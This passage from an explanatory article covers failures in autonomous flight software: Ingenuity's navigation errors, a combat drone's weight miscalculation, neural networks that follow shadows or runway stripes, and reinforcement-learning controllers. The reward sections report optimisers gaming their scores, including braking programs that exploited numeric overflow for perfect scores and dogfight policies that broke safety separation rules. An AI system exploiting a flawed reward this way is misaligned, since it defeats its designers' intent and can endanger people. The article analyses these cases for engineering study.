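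It still completed the flight and landed within about 5 metres of its target. Grip attributes much of this to the stability margin, the amount of extra error or delay a control loop can take before its swings grow instead of dying out.

A simple loop shows why there is such a limit. An aircraft has a tilt of 10 degrees, and at each step the controller removes half of the tilt it measures. With up-to-date measurements, the tilt falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and so on. With old measurements, the controller goes on correcting a tilt that is already gone:

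| Age of the measurement | First swing to the other side | Next swing back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.5° | 0.6° | Dies out quickly |
| 2 steps | 7.5° | 5.6° | Dies out slowly |
| 3 steps | 12.5° | 15° | Grows |

This loop can tolerate a delay of two steps but not three. A gentler controller, which removes only a fifth of the measured tilt, could easily tolerate three but would respond more slowly to gusts. The same principle applies to Ingenuity's loop, though it was more complicated because the gyroscopes and accelerometers still worked and only the camera corrections were mistimed. Ingenuity's engineers had designed in a larger margin for errors, including timing errors, than the first five flights needed.

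The engineers had also programmed Ingenuity to stop using the camera in the last part of the descent, to keep the motion estimate smooth. Once it did, the swings stopped, and the helicopter levelled off and touched down at the intended speed. Grip wrote that the timing weakness would have to be fixed.

### Ingenuity's last flight: too little to track

On its 72nd flight, on January 18, 2024, Ingenuity only had to climb 12 metres, hover, take pictures and land. It began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation software could no longer find enough features on the ground to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the surface and had stopped communicating.

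Engineers designed Ingenuity's camera navigation for flat, pebbly ground and a mission of up to five flights. This was its operational design domain, the declared conditions in which a system is meant to work. By its last flight, Ingenuity was flying over steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. The camera was working, but the patches of sand below looked much alike.

Without usable pictures, the software has to rely on its motion sensors, and a small error in attitude can then become an error in speed. If the estimated attitude is wrong by one degree, the software mistakes a little of Mars's gravity for sideways acceleration:

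3.71 × sin(1°) ≈ 0.065 metres per second squared

Over 12 seconds, the one-degree error puts the speed estimate off by about 0.8 metres per second. The controller then holds the estimated sideways speed at zero while the helicopter moves sideways at 0.8 metres per second. An autopilot makes the same kind of error when it holds exactly 3,000 feet on an altimeter that reads high. The one-degree error is only an illustration, but pictures taken after the flight indicate that navigation errors left Ingenuity moving sideways too fast at touchdown.

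JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the most likely sequence of events. The helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple hard and tipped quickly, which overloaded the spinning blades, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off. Grip, who investigated the crash from 100 million miles away, said the data also allowed other explanations. Ingenuity never flew again, so any fix will have to go into future Mars helicopters.

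This failure was less hidden than the one on the sixth flight, because the software had data showing that it had too few features. That is closer to a loss of function than to a misleading output. The speed estimate was misleading, however, and the software continued to use it for the landing.

### A combat drone with the wrong figures for its own weight

Software can also be wrong about the aircraft itself. On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A combat drone crashed shortly after takeoff in the California desert, after its autopilot miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. The error was in the flight autonomy, and nobody has blamed the "AI pilot". According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the company changed the software after a safety review and held a joint review with the Air Force before flights resumed.

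The company's president, David Alexander, gave more detail in an interview for *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). General Atomics has about 9.3 million flight hours on its standard autopilot, which it uses on long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot for tight turns, and that one had flown only about 43 times. This is little evidence of reliability, because an aircraft with a 1 in 15 chance of crashing on each flight would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 43 in a row.

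The new autopilot uses non-linear inversion. It starts with the desired motion and works backwards through the equations of flight to find the control movements that should produce it, rather than moving the controls in proportion to an error. The equations include the aircraft's weight and balance, so wrong figures for these lead to wrong commands even if every sensor is correct.

Suppose the autopilot wants a turn at 3 g. It calculates the necessary lift as three times the weight. If the aircraft really weighs 10 percent less than the software's figure, that lift produces 3.3 g. A wrong centre of gravity disturbs the pitch instead. Lift tends to rotate the aircraft around its centre of gravity, with a turning effect of

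lift × distance between the lift and the centre of gravity

For a four-tonne aircraft in level flight, an error of 10 centimetres in that distance has about the same effect as hanging 100 kilograms four metres from the balance point. The autopilot can correct some of this because it can measure that the nose is not moving as intended. It has less time to correct the error just after takeoff, when the aircraft is slow and low.

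Neither the company's statement nor Alexander's interview specifies the size of the error, or whether someone entered a wrong figure or the software calculated one from correct inputs. Aircraft software typically calculates weight from the empty weight, the fuel and the load instead of measuring it in flight, so one bad entry or formula can affect everything that depends on the result.

### Actions the software could not take back

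These cases suggest a pattern in which software takes an irreversible step based on a conclusion that no independent source has confirmed. Some cases fit this pattern much better than others.

Aurora's crash fits closely because idling the lift motors in the air was effectively irreversible, one sign of touchdown was enough to trigger it, and the radar altimeter, which could have contradicted that sign, was not used in the decision. The Amazon crashes also fit, whether or not rain was involved, if the lidar was the only source of the false height, as Bloomberg's account and Amazon's remedy both suggest.

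Ingenuity's sixth flight does not fit this pattern, which helps to explain why it ended well. The false corrections caused a long series of small control movements, and the helicopter could undo each one with the next. Only the landing was irreversible, and by then the software had stopped using the faulty source. Ingenuity's last flight fits the pattern only in part. The touchdown was irreversible and the speed estimate had no independent check, but the false estimate did not trigger the landing, which was already planned and would have been necessary before the battery ran out.

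The YFQ-42A is the weakest match. An autopilot adjusts the controls continuously, and nobody has described a single command that doomed the aircraft. Takeoff could count as the irreversible step, since the aircraft then depended on the wrong figures. The software could have checked its weight figure during the takeoff run, because a heavier aircraft gains speed more slowly at the same thrust. That check would have revealed little about the centre of gravity.

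These cases are also a skewed sample. A false conclusion that leads to an irreversible step tends to result in wreckage and an investigation, while one that leads to a small, correctable movement may leave only a log entry. The pattern is therefore better evidence of which errors destroy aircraft than of which errors are common.

Engineers can still list a system's irreversible actions in advance and require better evidence before the system takes them. For landing detection, the software can check whether the drone has landed by briefly reducing thrust, a step it can reverse. An accelerometer reads 1 g both in a steady hover and on the ground. If the software reduces thrust by 10 percent, the reading falls to 0.9 g in the air but stays at 1 g on the ground, because the ground then supports more of the weight. A hovering drone would lose about 2 centimetres of height in a test lasting a fifth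 of a second. Strong vibration could obscure this difference in readings, so the test would work better alongside a height sensor than in place of one.

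## How camera-based neural networks follow the wrong cue

Neural networks that interpret camera images can also give a flight system a false position. The best-studied example is TaxiNet, an experimental network designed to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. Boeing developed it under Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In simulation, the aircraft's own shadow alone caused the network to make errors.

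### From an image to a position

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of brightness values, three for each pixel. An image of 360 by 200 pixels, the size used in one set of TaxiNet experiments, contains 216,000 values. The network multiplies these values by its weights, adds up the results and passes them through more layers of the same kind. Early layers typically respond to small patterns such as edges, and later layers to combinations of those patterns.

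TaxiNet's last layer outputs the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A hand-written control law turns both into steering. Networks that detect runways or other aircraft output a box around each object with a confidence score, and the software ignores boxes that score below a threshold.

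Before deep learning, engineers designed the features by hand, as the National Academies report explains. They might have written code to search for a long white line. Training now selects the features, by adjusting the weights to reduce a quantity such as

training error = average of (estimated offset − true offset)²

This formula does not include the centreline, so the network can use any pattern that predicts the right number. Suppose every runway in the training images has an edge line 15 metres to the left of the centreline. The network can then get the offset by measuring the distance to the edge line and subtracting 15. Its training error will be as low as if it had used the centreline, or lower if the edge line is easier to make out. On a runway where the edge line is 20 metres from the centreline, the same calculation gives a centred aircraft an offset of 5 metres to the right.

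Researchers call this a spurious correlation, or shortcut learning. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a network that recognises boats by the blue background, and notes that researchers often attribute the problem to a bias in training towards simple patterns. It also proves, for the statistical models it analyses, that such a cue can improve the score on new data that resemble the training data, so a network can do better on an ordinary test because of the fault. A bigger network is not an easy fix, according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), because the problem may come from training to minimise the average error.

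### TaxiNet and the aircraft's own shadow

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. The camera was on the right wing and faced forward. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The company gave the network to researchers at Berkeley without telling them which images had trained it, so they did not know where to expect gaps. (The published figures come from a second round, for which the Berkeley team trained its own version. The results were qualitatively the same.)

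Each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft started at a random point up to 8 metres from the centreline, heading up to 30 degrees off its direction, in varied weather between 6 am and 6 pm. It passed if it came within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and then stayed there. In more than 4,000 runs, it passed 55 percent of the time and left the runway 9 percent of the time. The researchers then repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every time, so the steering law had not caused the failures.

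TaxiNet's failures depended heavily on the time of day. It failed consistently in the dim light of early morning and did well in late morning and at noon. On clear afternoons its performance was erratic, and at 2 pm it did better under dark cloud than in sunshine. Brightness could not explain the afternoon results, since noon was the brightest time. Comparing the images, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter. When they repeated the clear-weather runs with the simulator's shadows switched off, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

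This is good evidence that the shadow was the cause, because nothing else changed between the two sets of runs. The mechanism is less clear. The edge of the shadow may have resembled a line on the ground, or the training images may have contained too few shadows for the network to learn to ignore them.

The team also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway, but its effect was negligible. The worst spot was about 1,450 metres along, where a crossing runway interrupts both the centreline and the edge markings. The aircraft veered completely off the runway there.

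### A stripe at the side of the runway

A painted marking caused a different failure. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) simulated a Cessna Caravan taxiing with TaxiNet at 5 metres per second at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. They used X-Plane to render the camera's view from a dense grid of positions and headings, recorded the steering command for each, and calculated which starting points would eventually take the aircraft off the runway, 10 metres from the centreline.

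One group of unsafe starting points was oddly large. From there, the network's estimates matched the position of a marking at the side of the runway instead of the centreline, and the aircraft steered towards the marking and off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the image with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dim to matter. When they gradually blended the bright morning version of the marking into the night image, the error in the estimated offset grew as the marking became brighter.

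Darkness did not generally help. When the aircraft started near the left edge, further along the same runway, it taxied safely in the morning but left the runway at night because the centreline was too faint. Camera position also mattered. A camera on the right wing captures less of the runway when the aircraft is right of the centreline, and more of the starting points on that side were unsafe.

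A follow-up paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), covered five runways and more kinds of light and weather. At Grant County, the aircraft's evening shadow made little difference. This may still be consistent with the Berkeley result, because the two teams appear to have used separately trained versions of the network and they defined failure differently. Chakraborty and colleagues counted a failure only when the aircraft left the runway, while an error of 1.5 metres was enough to fail the Berkeley test. If the versions do differ, a list of cues that mislead one network will be a poor guide to what misleads another, even when both do the same job.

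### Straight, steady and two metres off

What happens to the aircraft depends on whether the error repeats from one image to the next. Let the true offset and heading error be positive to the right. The control law turns the aircraft at

turn rate = −k1 × (estimated offset) − k2 × (heading error)

and the aircraft moves sideways at

sideways speed = forward speed × sin(heading error)

Now suppose the network's estimate is always the true offset plus a constant b. The aircraft settles when its offset and its heading have both stopped changing. A sideways speed of zero requires a heading error of zero, and a turn rate of zero then requires

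−k1 × (true offset + b) = 0, so true offset = −b

The table is for an aircraft that starts on the centreline with b equal to 2 metres. It uses the speed and gains from Chakraborty and Bansal's model, simplified for small angles, so k1 is 0.74 degrees per second for each metre and k2 is 0.44 degrees per second for each degree.

| Time | True offset | Heading error | Offset the network reports |
|---|---|---|---|
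| 0 s | 0 m | 0° | 2.0 m |
| 5 s | −0.8 m | −2.3° | 1.2 m |
| 10 s | −1.6 m | −1.2° | 0.4 m |
| 20 s | −2.0 m | −0.1° | 0.0 m |

The aircraft started in the right place and broke Boeing's 1.5-metre limit within ten seconds, although the last column alone makes it look as if it started off-centre and corrected itself smoothly. As with the altimeter that reads 300 feet high, a better controller does not help, and no choice of k1 and k2 changes where the aircraft ends up. Adding a term that accumulates past errors, a common fix for a steady offset, does not help either, because the reported offset is already zero.

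Compare a network whose error is also 2 metres in every image, but to the left or right at random. At ten images a second, the errors over ten seconds typically average out to about

2 / √100 = 0.2 metres

and the aircraft turns too slowly to follow them individually. With the same gains, it would typically wander by less than 20 centimetres. The average size of the error is 2 metres for both networks, and only one of them breaks the limit.

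A constant error in the estimated heading also shifts the aircraft sideways by k2/k1 times the error. With these gains, the shift is about 0.6 metres per degree, so a 3-degree error would exceed the limit. The engineer can reduce this effect by raising k1 relative to k2.

Real errors fall between constant and random. A shadow hardly moves within the picture during a 30-second run, but a runway marking may pass out of view in a few seconds. The error also changes as the aircraft's movement changes the view. Chakraborty and colleagues found some starting points from which the aircraft recovered despite a large network error, and others from which it left the runway even though the error was small.

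### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on new sets of images, each the same size as the original set, so any improvement came from better coverage rather than more data.

| Training images | Runs passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Varied conditions, chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied conditions, evenly spread | 83% | 0.6% |
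| Extra emphasis on the runway crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on varied images removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, which suggests that the original set had covered those conditions poorly, but it did not fix the problem at the runway crossing. Training on a set that emphasised the crossing kept the aircraft on the runway there in most runs. However, the aircraft still typically strayed by several metres there, and it performed worse over the rest of the runway than with the other two new sets. The researchers also trained a retrained network further with 20 percent more images, all from around the crossing, and its overall pass rate fell from 82 to 73 percent.

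Chakraborty and colleagues got a similar result when they added images of known failures from one runway to the training set. The set of unsafe starting points shrank by 20 percent. The network's average error fell by 10 percent on a runway at Atlanta that had supplied none of the new images. But the retrained network did worse than the old one from some starting points at Atlanta, and the aircraft still failed where another runway merged from the right.

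Fremont and colleagues point out that a failure rate of 14 percent is far too high for an aircraft. TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy, so its pass rates are weak evidence about the networks that companies are building in 2026. Researchers now use it mostly as a test case for mathematical proofs, as in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026).

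### Finding a runway from the air

Much of the newer work on aircraft cameras concerns landing. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the usual arrangement:

1. A network finds the runway in the image, and the software crops the image around it.
2. A second step locates features such as the runway's four corners.
3. Geometry converts the positions of those features into the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

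An error in the crop carries through to the position estimate. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a version that keeps only the candidate with the highest confidence score. If a parallel taxiway scored higher than the runway in such a system, the later steps could produce a precise, plausible position relative to the taxiway.

Software has little to measure when the runway is far away. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 metres wide covers fewer than 7 pixels at a distance of 6 kilometres. If software judged distance from that width alone, an error of one extra pixel would make the runway seem almost 800 metres too close. Real systems use more than the width, but they work from the same few pixels. Near the ground, the problem is instead that the runway's corners may move out of the picture or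 be hidden. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) therefore detects the runway's lines as well as its corners, though it does not measure whether this improves the estimated position.

Real landing images are scarce, so many researchers train on LARD, a public dataset (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). Most of its images come from Google Earth, and a smaller number are hand-labelled frames from real landings. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found that only about 64 percent of the training images fell within an operational design domain that required a single, fully visible runway in clear daylight. A network trained on all of them therefore has fewer relevant examples to learn from than the dataset's size suggests, though training on the others isn't necessarily harmful.

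*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents the second version of the dataset, which has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports. Three of its five image sources are based on satellite pictures and two on flight simulators. About half of the airports are reserved for testing, so a network cannot score well by memorising the airports it was trained on.

Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors that differed only in the source of their images. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images of unfamiliar airports but poorly on images from every other source, apparently because it had learned how X-Plane draws runways. The detector trained on all five sources performed best on average. Both teams tested TaxiNet only in X-Plane, so the shadow and the stripe may have more or less influence on a real runway than they had in the simulator.

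They also trained a detector only on runways that the aircraft was correctly positioned to approach. It still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the permitted approach. Declaring an operational design domain does not stop a network from giving answers outside it, and the box the network draws does not show whether the aircraft is inside that domain.

A runway detector trained only on daytime images can perform much worse at night. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, including Airbus researchers, trained a detector on 1,000 real daytime photographs. They measured its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many runways the detector finds, how many false ones it reports and how closely its boxes fit. At eight new airports, it scored 58.6 by day and 15.2 at night. Adding 10,000 simulated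 images, half of them night scenes, raised the night score to about 43, although the training set still had no real night photographs. The daytime score also rose, to about 67, so a large gap remained.

In one example from Chigot and colleagues, the detector trained on daytime photographs found no runway at night. That is a loss of function, whereas a high-confidence box around the wrong strip of lights would be a misleading output. Average precision combines both kinds of error in one score.

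### Training on what an error costs

When a collision-avoidance network draws no box around another aircraft, the software treats the sky as clear. Such a miss matters most when there is just enough time left to climb or descend. It matters little when the other aircraft is a minute away, because many more images will follow, and it may change nothing when the aircraft is a second away, because it is too late to get out of the way.

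Ordinary training treats all of these misses alike. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, added a term for the danger that each error causes:

new training error = usual error + λ × risk of that error

Here λ sets how much the risk counts. To calculate the risk, they modelled how encounters between two aircraft unfold and compared the expected outcomes after a detection and after a miss. They used the same calculation to choose training images, with more from situations where a miss would have serious consequences.

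They tested the detectors in 1,000 simulated encounters, each of which would have led to a near mid-air collision without an avoidance manoeuvre. They defined this as two aircraft coming within 100 metres of each other horizontally and 50 metres vertically. Choosing images by risk cut near-collisions by 33 percent compared with a detector trained in the ordinary way. Combining this with the new training error cut them by 37 percent. The new training error made only a slight difference by itself, so most of the benefit came from the choice of images.

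The aircraft in these encounters flew in straight lines, and the calculation ignored false alarms on the grounds that they reduce efficiency but not safety. Ignoring them is reasonable for a simulated encounter between two aircraft. In service, however, frequent false alarms might lead an operator to raise the detection threshold, which would cause some of the misses to return.

The result also helps to explain why a good average score is weak evidence of safety. Imagine that 3 percent of a taxiing network's test images contain a strong shadow. The network is wrong by 4 metres in those and by 0.2 metres in the rest:

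0.03 × 4 + 0.97 × 0.2 ≈ 0.31 metres

An average error of 31 centimetres is well below the limit of 1.5 metres. But in use, the shadowed images come one after another on the same sunny afternoon instead of being scattered among the others, so the error behaves like the constant b.

Reporting the score separately for each hour of the day would reveal that afternoon's failure, but not the one at Grant County, where a stripe misled the network only from certain positions on one stretch of runway. Chakraborty and Bansal estimated that a random search needed an average of 145 simulated runs to find the Grant County failure once.

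## Controllers trained by trial and error, and their test flights

TaxiNet only estimated a position, and a hand-written control law steered the aircraft. For other experimental aircraft, engineers train the control law itself by reinforcement learning. Most of what researchers know about such controllers comes from simulation, but since December 2022 several have also flown the X-62A, the Air Force's modified F-16.

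### How a simulator trains a controller

Engineers call the trained controller a policy. It is usually a neural network that takes in the aircraft's state and outputs control commands. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion, in *Enhanced Safety Through AI*, trained a policy at the University of Malta to fly a simulated Airbus A320. Its inputs included altitude, airspeed, attitude, weight, current control positions, and the target altitude and airspeed. It set the elevator and thrust ten times a second.

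Training is a long series of practice flights:

1. The simulator starts the aircraft at a random altitude, speed and weight, and picks a random target.
2. The policy issues a command, with some randomness added so that it tries different things.
3. The simulator calculates how the aircraft responds and returns a reward, a number that is higher when the aircraft is closer to its target.
4. After 256 flights of up to two minutes each, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that commands that led to high rewards become more likely.

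Nobody has to specify the right command for any situation. The procedure looks for the policy with the highest total reward, which it usually calculates as

total = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, used a γ of 0.99 for combat policies that issued 50 commands a second. A penalty one second ahead then counts for 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, of its full value, and one ten seconds ahead counts for less than 1 percent. Training therefore does little to discourage a manoeuvre that brings reward now but causes trouble ten seconds later.

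### Rewards that leave something out

Reward errors are older than today's neural networks. In 1997 the computer scientist Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to look for a better way to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. This kind of search generates many candidates, keeps those with the best scores and varies them to make the next generation. Like reinforcement learning, it optimizes for a score, so it can go wrong in the same way.

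*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, describes a simulation in which near-perfect ways to brake an aircraft appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These solutions braked with enormous force. The simulator could not store very large numbers, so values above its limit rolled over to zero. (In a 16-bit memory location, for example, 65,535 plus 1 gives 0.) Because the score favoured low stress on the aircraft and the pilot, a force large enough to overflow could earn a perfect score.

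These results were suspiciously good. A loophole that improved the score by only a few percent could have passed for good design. Feldt (1998) later tested 80 evolved braking programs on 10,000 cases to see whether they failed in different situations. If so, a vote among them could mask the failures of a minority. Their failures did differ, but those of the best programs differed only to a limited extent. Voting among several trained controllers may therefore leave some common-mode errors in place.

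A reward can also omit something every pilot takes for granted, such as the need to avoid a collision. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams built software to fly simulated F-16s in close combat. In the August 2020 final, the winning policy, from the small company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 instructor 5–0. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of its success to accurate gun attacks from the front. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the policy flew straight at its opponent while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

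Air Force training rules forbid this. Pilots have to stay at least 500 feet apart, and they may not take gunshots from close to head-on. The simulation had neither rule, and both aircraft broke them "routinely", DARPA's programme manager, Daniel Javorsek, said in Aviation Week's *DARPA*. The scoring formula in Pope and colleagues' paper shows why head-on attacks were attractive. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever it kept it inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away:

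damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

The formula does not include the direction of approach. Damage builds up two and a half times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,000, and there is no penalty for passing 100 feet from the opponent.

Pope and colleagues' own entry, which Lockheed Martin submitted, came second. It switched between three policies. One policy's reward favoured a position behind the opponent, and it learned to attack from there. The reward for the other two left out the opponent's orientation, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. That reward penalised flying too low but not flying too close. The policies also trained from different starting positions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

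Whether the head-on attacks count as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. The training rules don't apply in real combat, and the instructor who lost said he would be glad to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him. But an aircraft that destroys its opponent at such close range may fly into the debris, and the simulation also left out debris.

In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), Javorsek raised a more general worry that the software might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered. A win in the simulator cannot rule that out, since Feldt's braking programs also had excellent scores.

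Designers can add the missing item to the reward. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion found that their policy sometimes flew just below the angle of attack at which the wing stalls, so they added a small reward for staying at lower angles. But DeMay and colleagues point out that hand-written additions like this often encourage unintended behaviour. Such additions also correct only the omissions that somebody has noticed.

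### Habits that work only in the simulator

Even with a good reward, a policy may depend on details of the simulator that are wrong for the real aircraft. A simulated elevator may move instantly on command, while a real one takes time. The simulator may also leave out wing bending, or the wear that makes one aircraft respond differently from another of the same type.

Pope and colleagues found that a policy could be sensitive to much smaller differences. When they moved a trained policy to a different model of graphics processor, the same inputs gave outputs that differed by around 0.000001, probably because the processors rounded numbers differently. The policy acted 50 times a second, and each difference changed the next input, so the simulated F-16 soon drifted off its original path. Sometimes a win became a loss, or the reverse. The team reduced the problem by cutting the inputs to six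 decimal places and the commands to two.

A close dogfight is an extreme case because a slight change in aim can decide it. In most flying, feedback corrects small deviations, and a different path is not necessarily worse. But any simulator differs from a real aircraft by far more than a rounding error, so engineers cannot assume that a policy will fly the aircraft the same way it flew in simulation.

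Rapid control oscillation is a common result of training in a simulator that does not charge for it. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion found that very fast, erratic movements of the controls had little effect on their reward, so nothing in training discouraged them. On a real aircraft, such movements wear out the actuators and can shake the structure. The two researchers added a small reward for keeping each command close to the one before. An invented example shows how such a term changes which policy wins. Suppose the reward is minus the altitude error in feet, and the penalty is 0.5 for each degree that the elevator moves between steps:

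| Policy | Average altitude error | Elevator movement per step | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 5 ft | 0.1° | −5 | −5.05 |
| Twitchy | 4 ft | 4° | −4 | −6 |

Without the penalty, training selects the twitchy policy because it is a foot more accurate. If the penalty is too large, training selects a policy that hardly moves the elevator and responds late to gusts.

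Delay makes oscillation worse. The simple loop that illustrated Ingenuity's swings became unstable when its measurements were three steps old, which is only 60 milliseconds at 50 commands a second. Training in a simulator without delay does not teach a policy to make gentler corrections, because strong ones work well there.

Issuing fewer commands per second is another way to get smoother control. Heron's policy issued about 10 a second, while many of its competitors seemed to use 50. The company's lead developer told Aviation Week that this smoothness helped the policy keep its aim steady. Engineers can also filter the output, but filtering adds delay. Averaging the last five commands at 50 a second, for example, adds about 40 milliseconds.

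A broader remedy is to train in many slightly different simulators, varying quantities such as weight, drag and delay at random. A policy that does well in all of them cannot depend on the exact value of any one quantity. James Wang, an Air Force flight test engineer who worked on the X-62A, told Aerospace America that the hope was that the real aircraft would fall within the range of variations. This works only for the quantities the engineers thought to vary. If every simulator has a rigid wing, the real aircraft's flexible wing is still outside the training conditions.

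### Training against false sensor readings

The policies in the AlphaDogfight Trials received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, without sensor noise. Training on only correct readings does not reward a policy for discounting wrong ones. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion tried to change this by training a second network, which they called the Gremlin, to mislead the network flying the aircraft.

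The Gremlin could add an error of up to 10 degrees in either direction to the angle-of-attack reading, and it received a reward whenever the aircraft stalled. The flying policy trained first on its own and then against the Gremlin, and both networks kept improving. To do well, the policy had to rely on readings the Gremlin could not change, such as pitch and airspeed. In principle, it could learn something like the earlier check of angle of attack against pitch and climb.

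The researchers then put the simulated A320 into a stall and compared this policy with one trained without the Gremlin. They ran 100 tests at each of four altitudes for every type of sensor error. They counted the aircraft as back at its target speed if it got within about 12 knots of that speed.

| Angle-of-attack reading | Without Gremlin: average time above 15° | Without Gremlin: back at target speed | With Gremlin: average time above 15° | With Gremlin: back at target speed |
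|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 s | 100% | 10.2 s | 90% |
| Wrong by a fixed random amount | 0.5 s | 87% | 9.9 s | 89% |
| Drifting steadily down | 35.2 s | 0% | 10.2 s | 93% |
| Drifting steadily up | 35.8 s | 0% | 10.5 s | 91% |

The policy trained with accurate sensors handled a fixed sensor error fairly well but failed completely when the reading drifted. In one example, a reading that drifted downward led it into a second stall.

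Training against the Gremlin made the results nearly independent of the sensor error. It also helped the aircraft return to its original altitude. When the sensor readings were correct, the aircraft got back to within 200 feet of that altitude in 82 percent of runs, compared with 32 percent for the other policy.

Training against the Gremlin made the policy perform worse when the sensor was working properly. As the first row of the table shows, it left the aircraft at a high angle of attack for 10 seconds on average instead of half a second. The policy had most likely learned to give the sensor little weight, which would also explain why all four of its results are so similar. It is hard to tell from an average how serious this is. The aircraft may have spent 10 seconds at a high angle in every run, or it may have recovered quickly in most runs and never recovered in about one in twelve.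 The second would be worse, and it would fit with the 10 percent of runs in which the aircraft did not get back to its target speed.

The Gremlin also falsified only one sensor, the angle of attack. A policy that learns to rely less on that sensor may depend more on airspeed, and nobody tested it with a false airspeed. The comparison uses only one training run of each kind, and reinforcement learning often gives different results when engineers repeat it with different random numbers.

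The researchers also tested the policy with the aircraft's centre of gravity moved 50 inches forwards or backwards, which they had never done in training. The YFQ-42A's conventional autopilot had miscalculated that aircraft's centre of gravity. At 20,000 feet, the policy brought the A320 back to its target speed in every run. At 32,000 feet, where the air is thinner and the margin above the stall is smaller, it succeeded in 47 percent of runs. The researchers did not report this test for the policy that trained without the Gremlin, so the results are not evidence that the Gremlin helped.

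### The X-62A from 2022 to 2025

All of these results come from simulators. The X-62A is the main public source of evidence about learned controllers in a full-size fighter. It carries safety pilots, who can switch the AI off, and its software also enforces limits.

Learned controllers first flew the VISTA X-62 in December 2022. Two military research programmes shared 12 flights that month, according to The Aviationist, and AI controlled the aircraft for more than 17 hours, according to Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023). Four organisations supplied algorithms for DARPA's part, and all the opponents were simulated. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", in an announcement reprinted by SpaceWar as *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation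 to Live Flight* (2023). He did not describe the differences or say how large they were.

In 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force release, reports that the team made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The 21 flights apparently include those that led up to the dogfights. In nose-to-nose passes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second from a collision. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

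The live tests restored rules that the AlphaDogfight simulation had left out. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, gives a minimum separation of 1,000 feet and a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet. It also gives the standard for policies, which included winning more than 90 percent of matches started in an attacking position. Neither Shield AI nor Kohler reports the results of the real dogfights or how often the AI came close to breaking a rule.

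Shield AI describes one specific problem from early flights, when pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested limiting the closing speed according to distance, and engineers built that limit into the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately but gives no figures. It attributes the problem to a difference between simulation and real flight, but the reward may also have contributed, since AlphaDogfight policies also rushed at their opponents when the scoring didn't discourage it.

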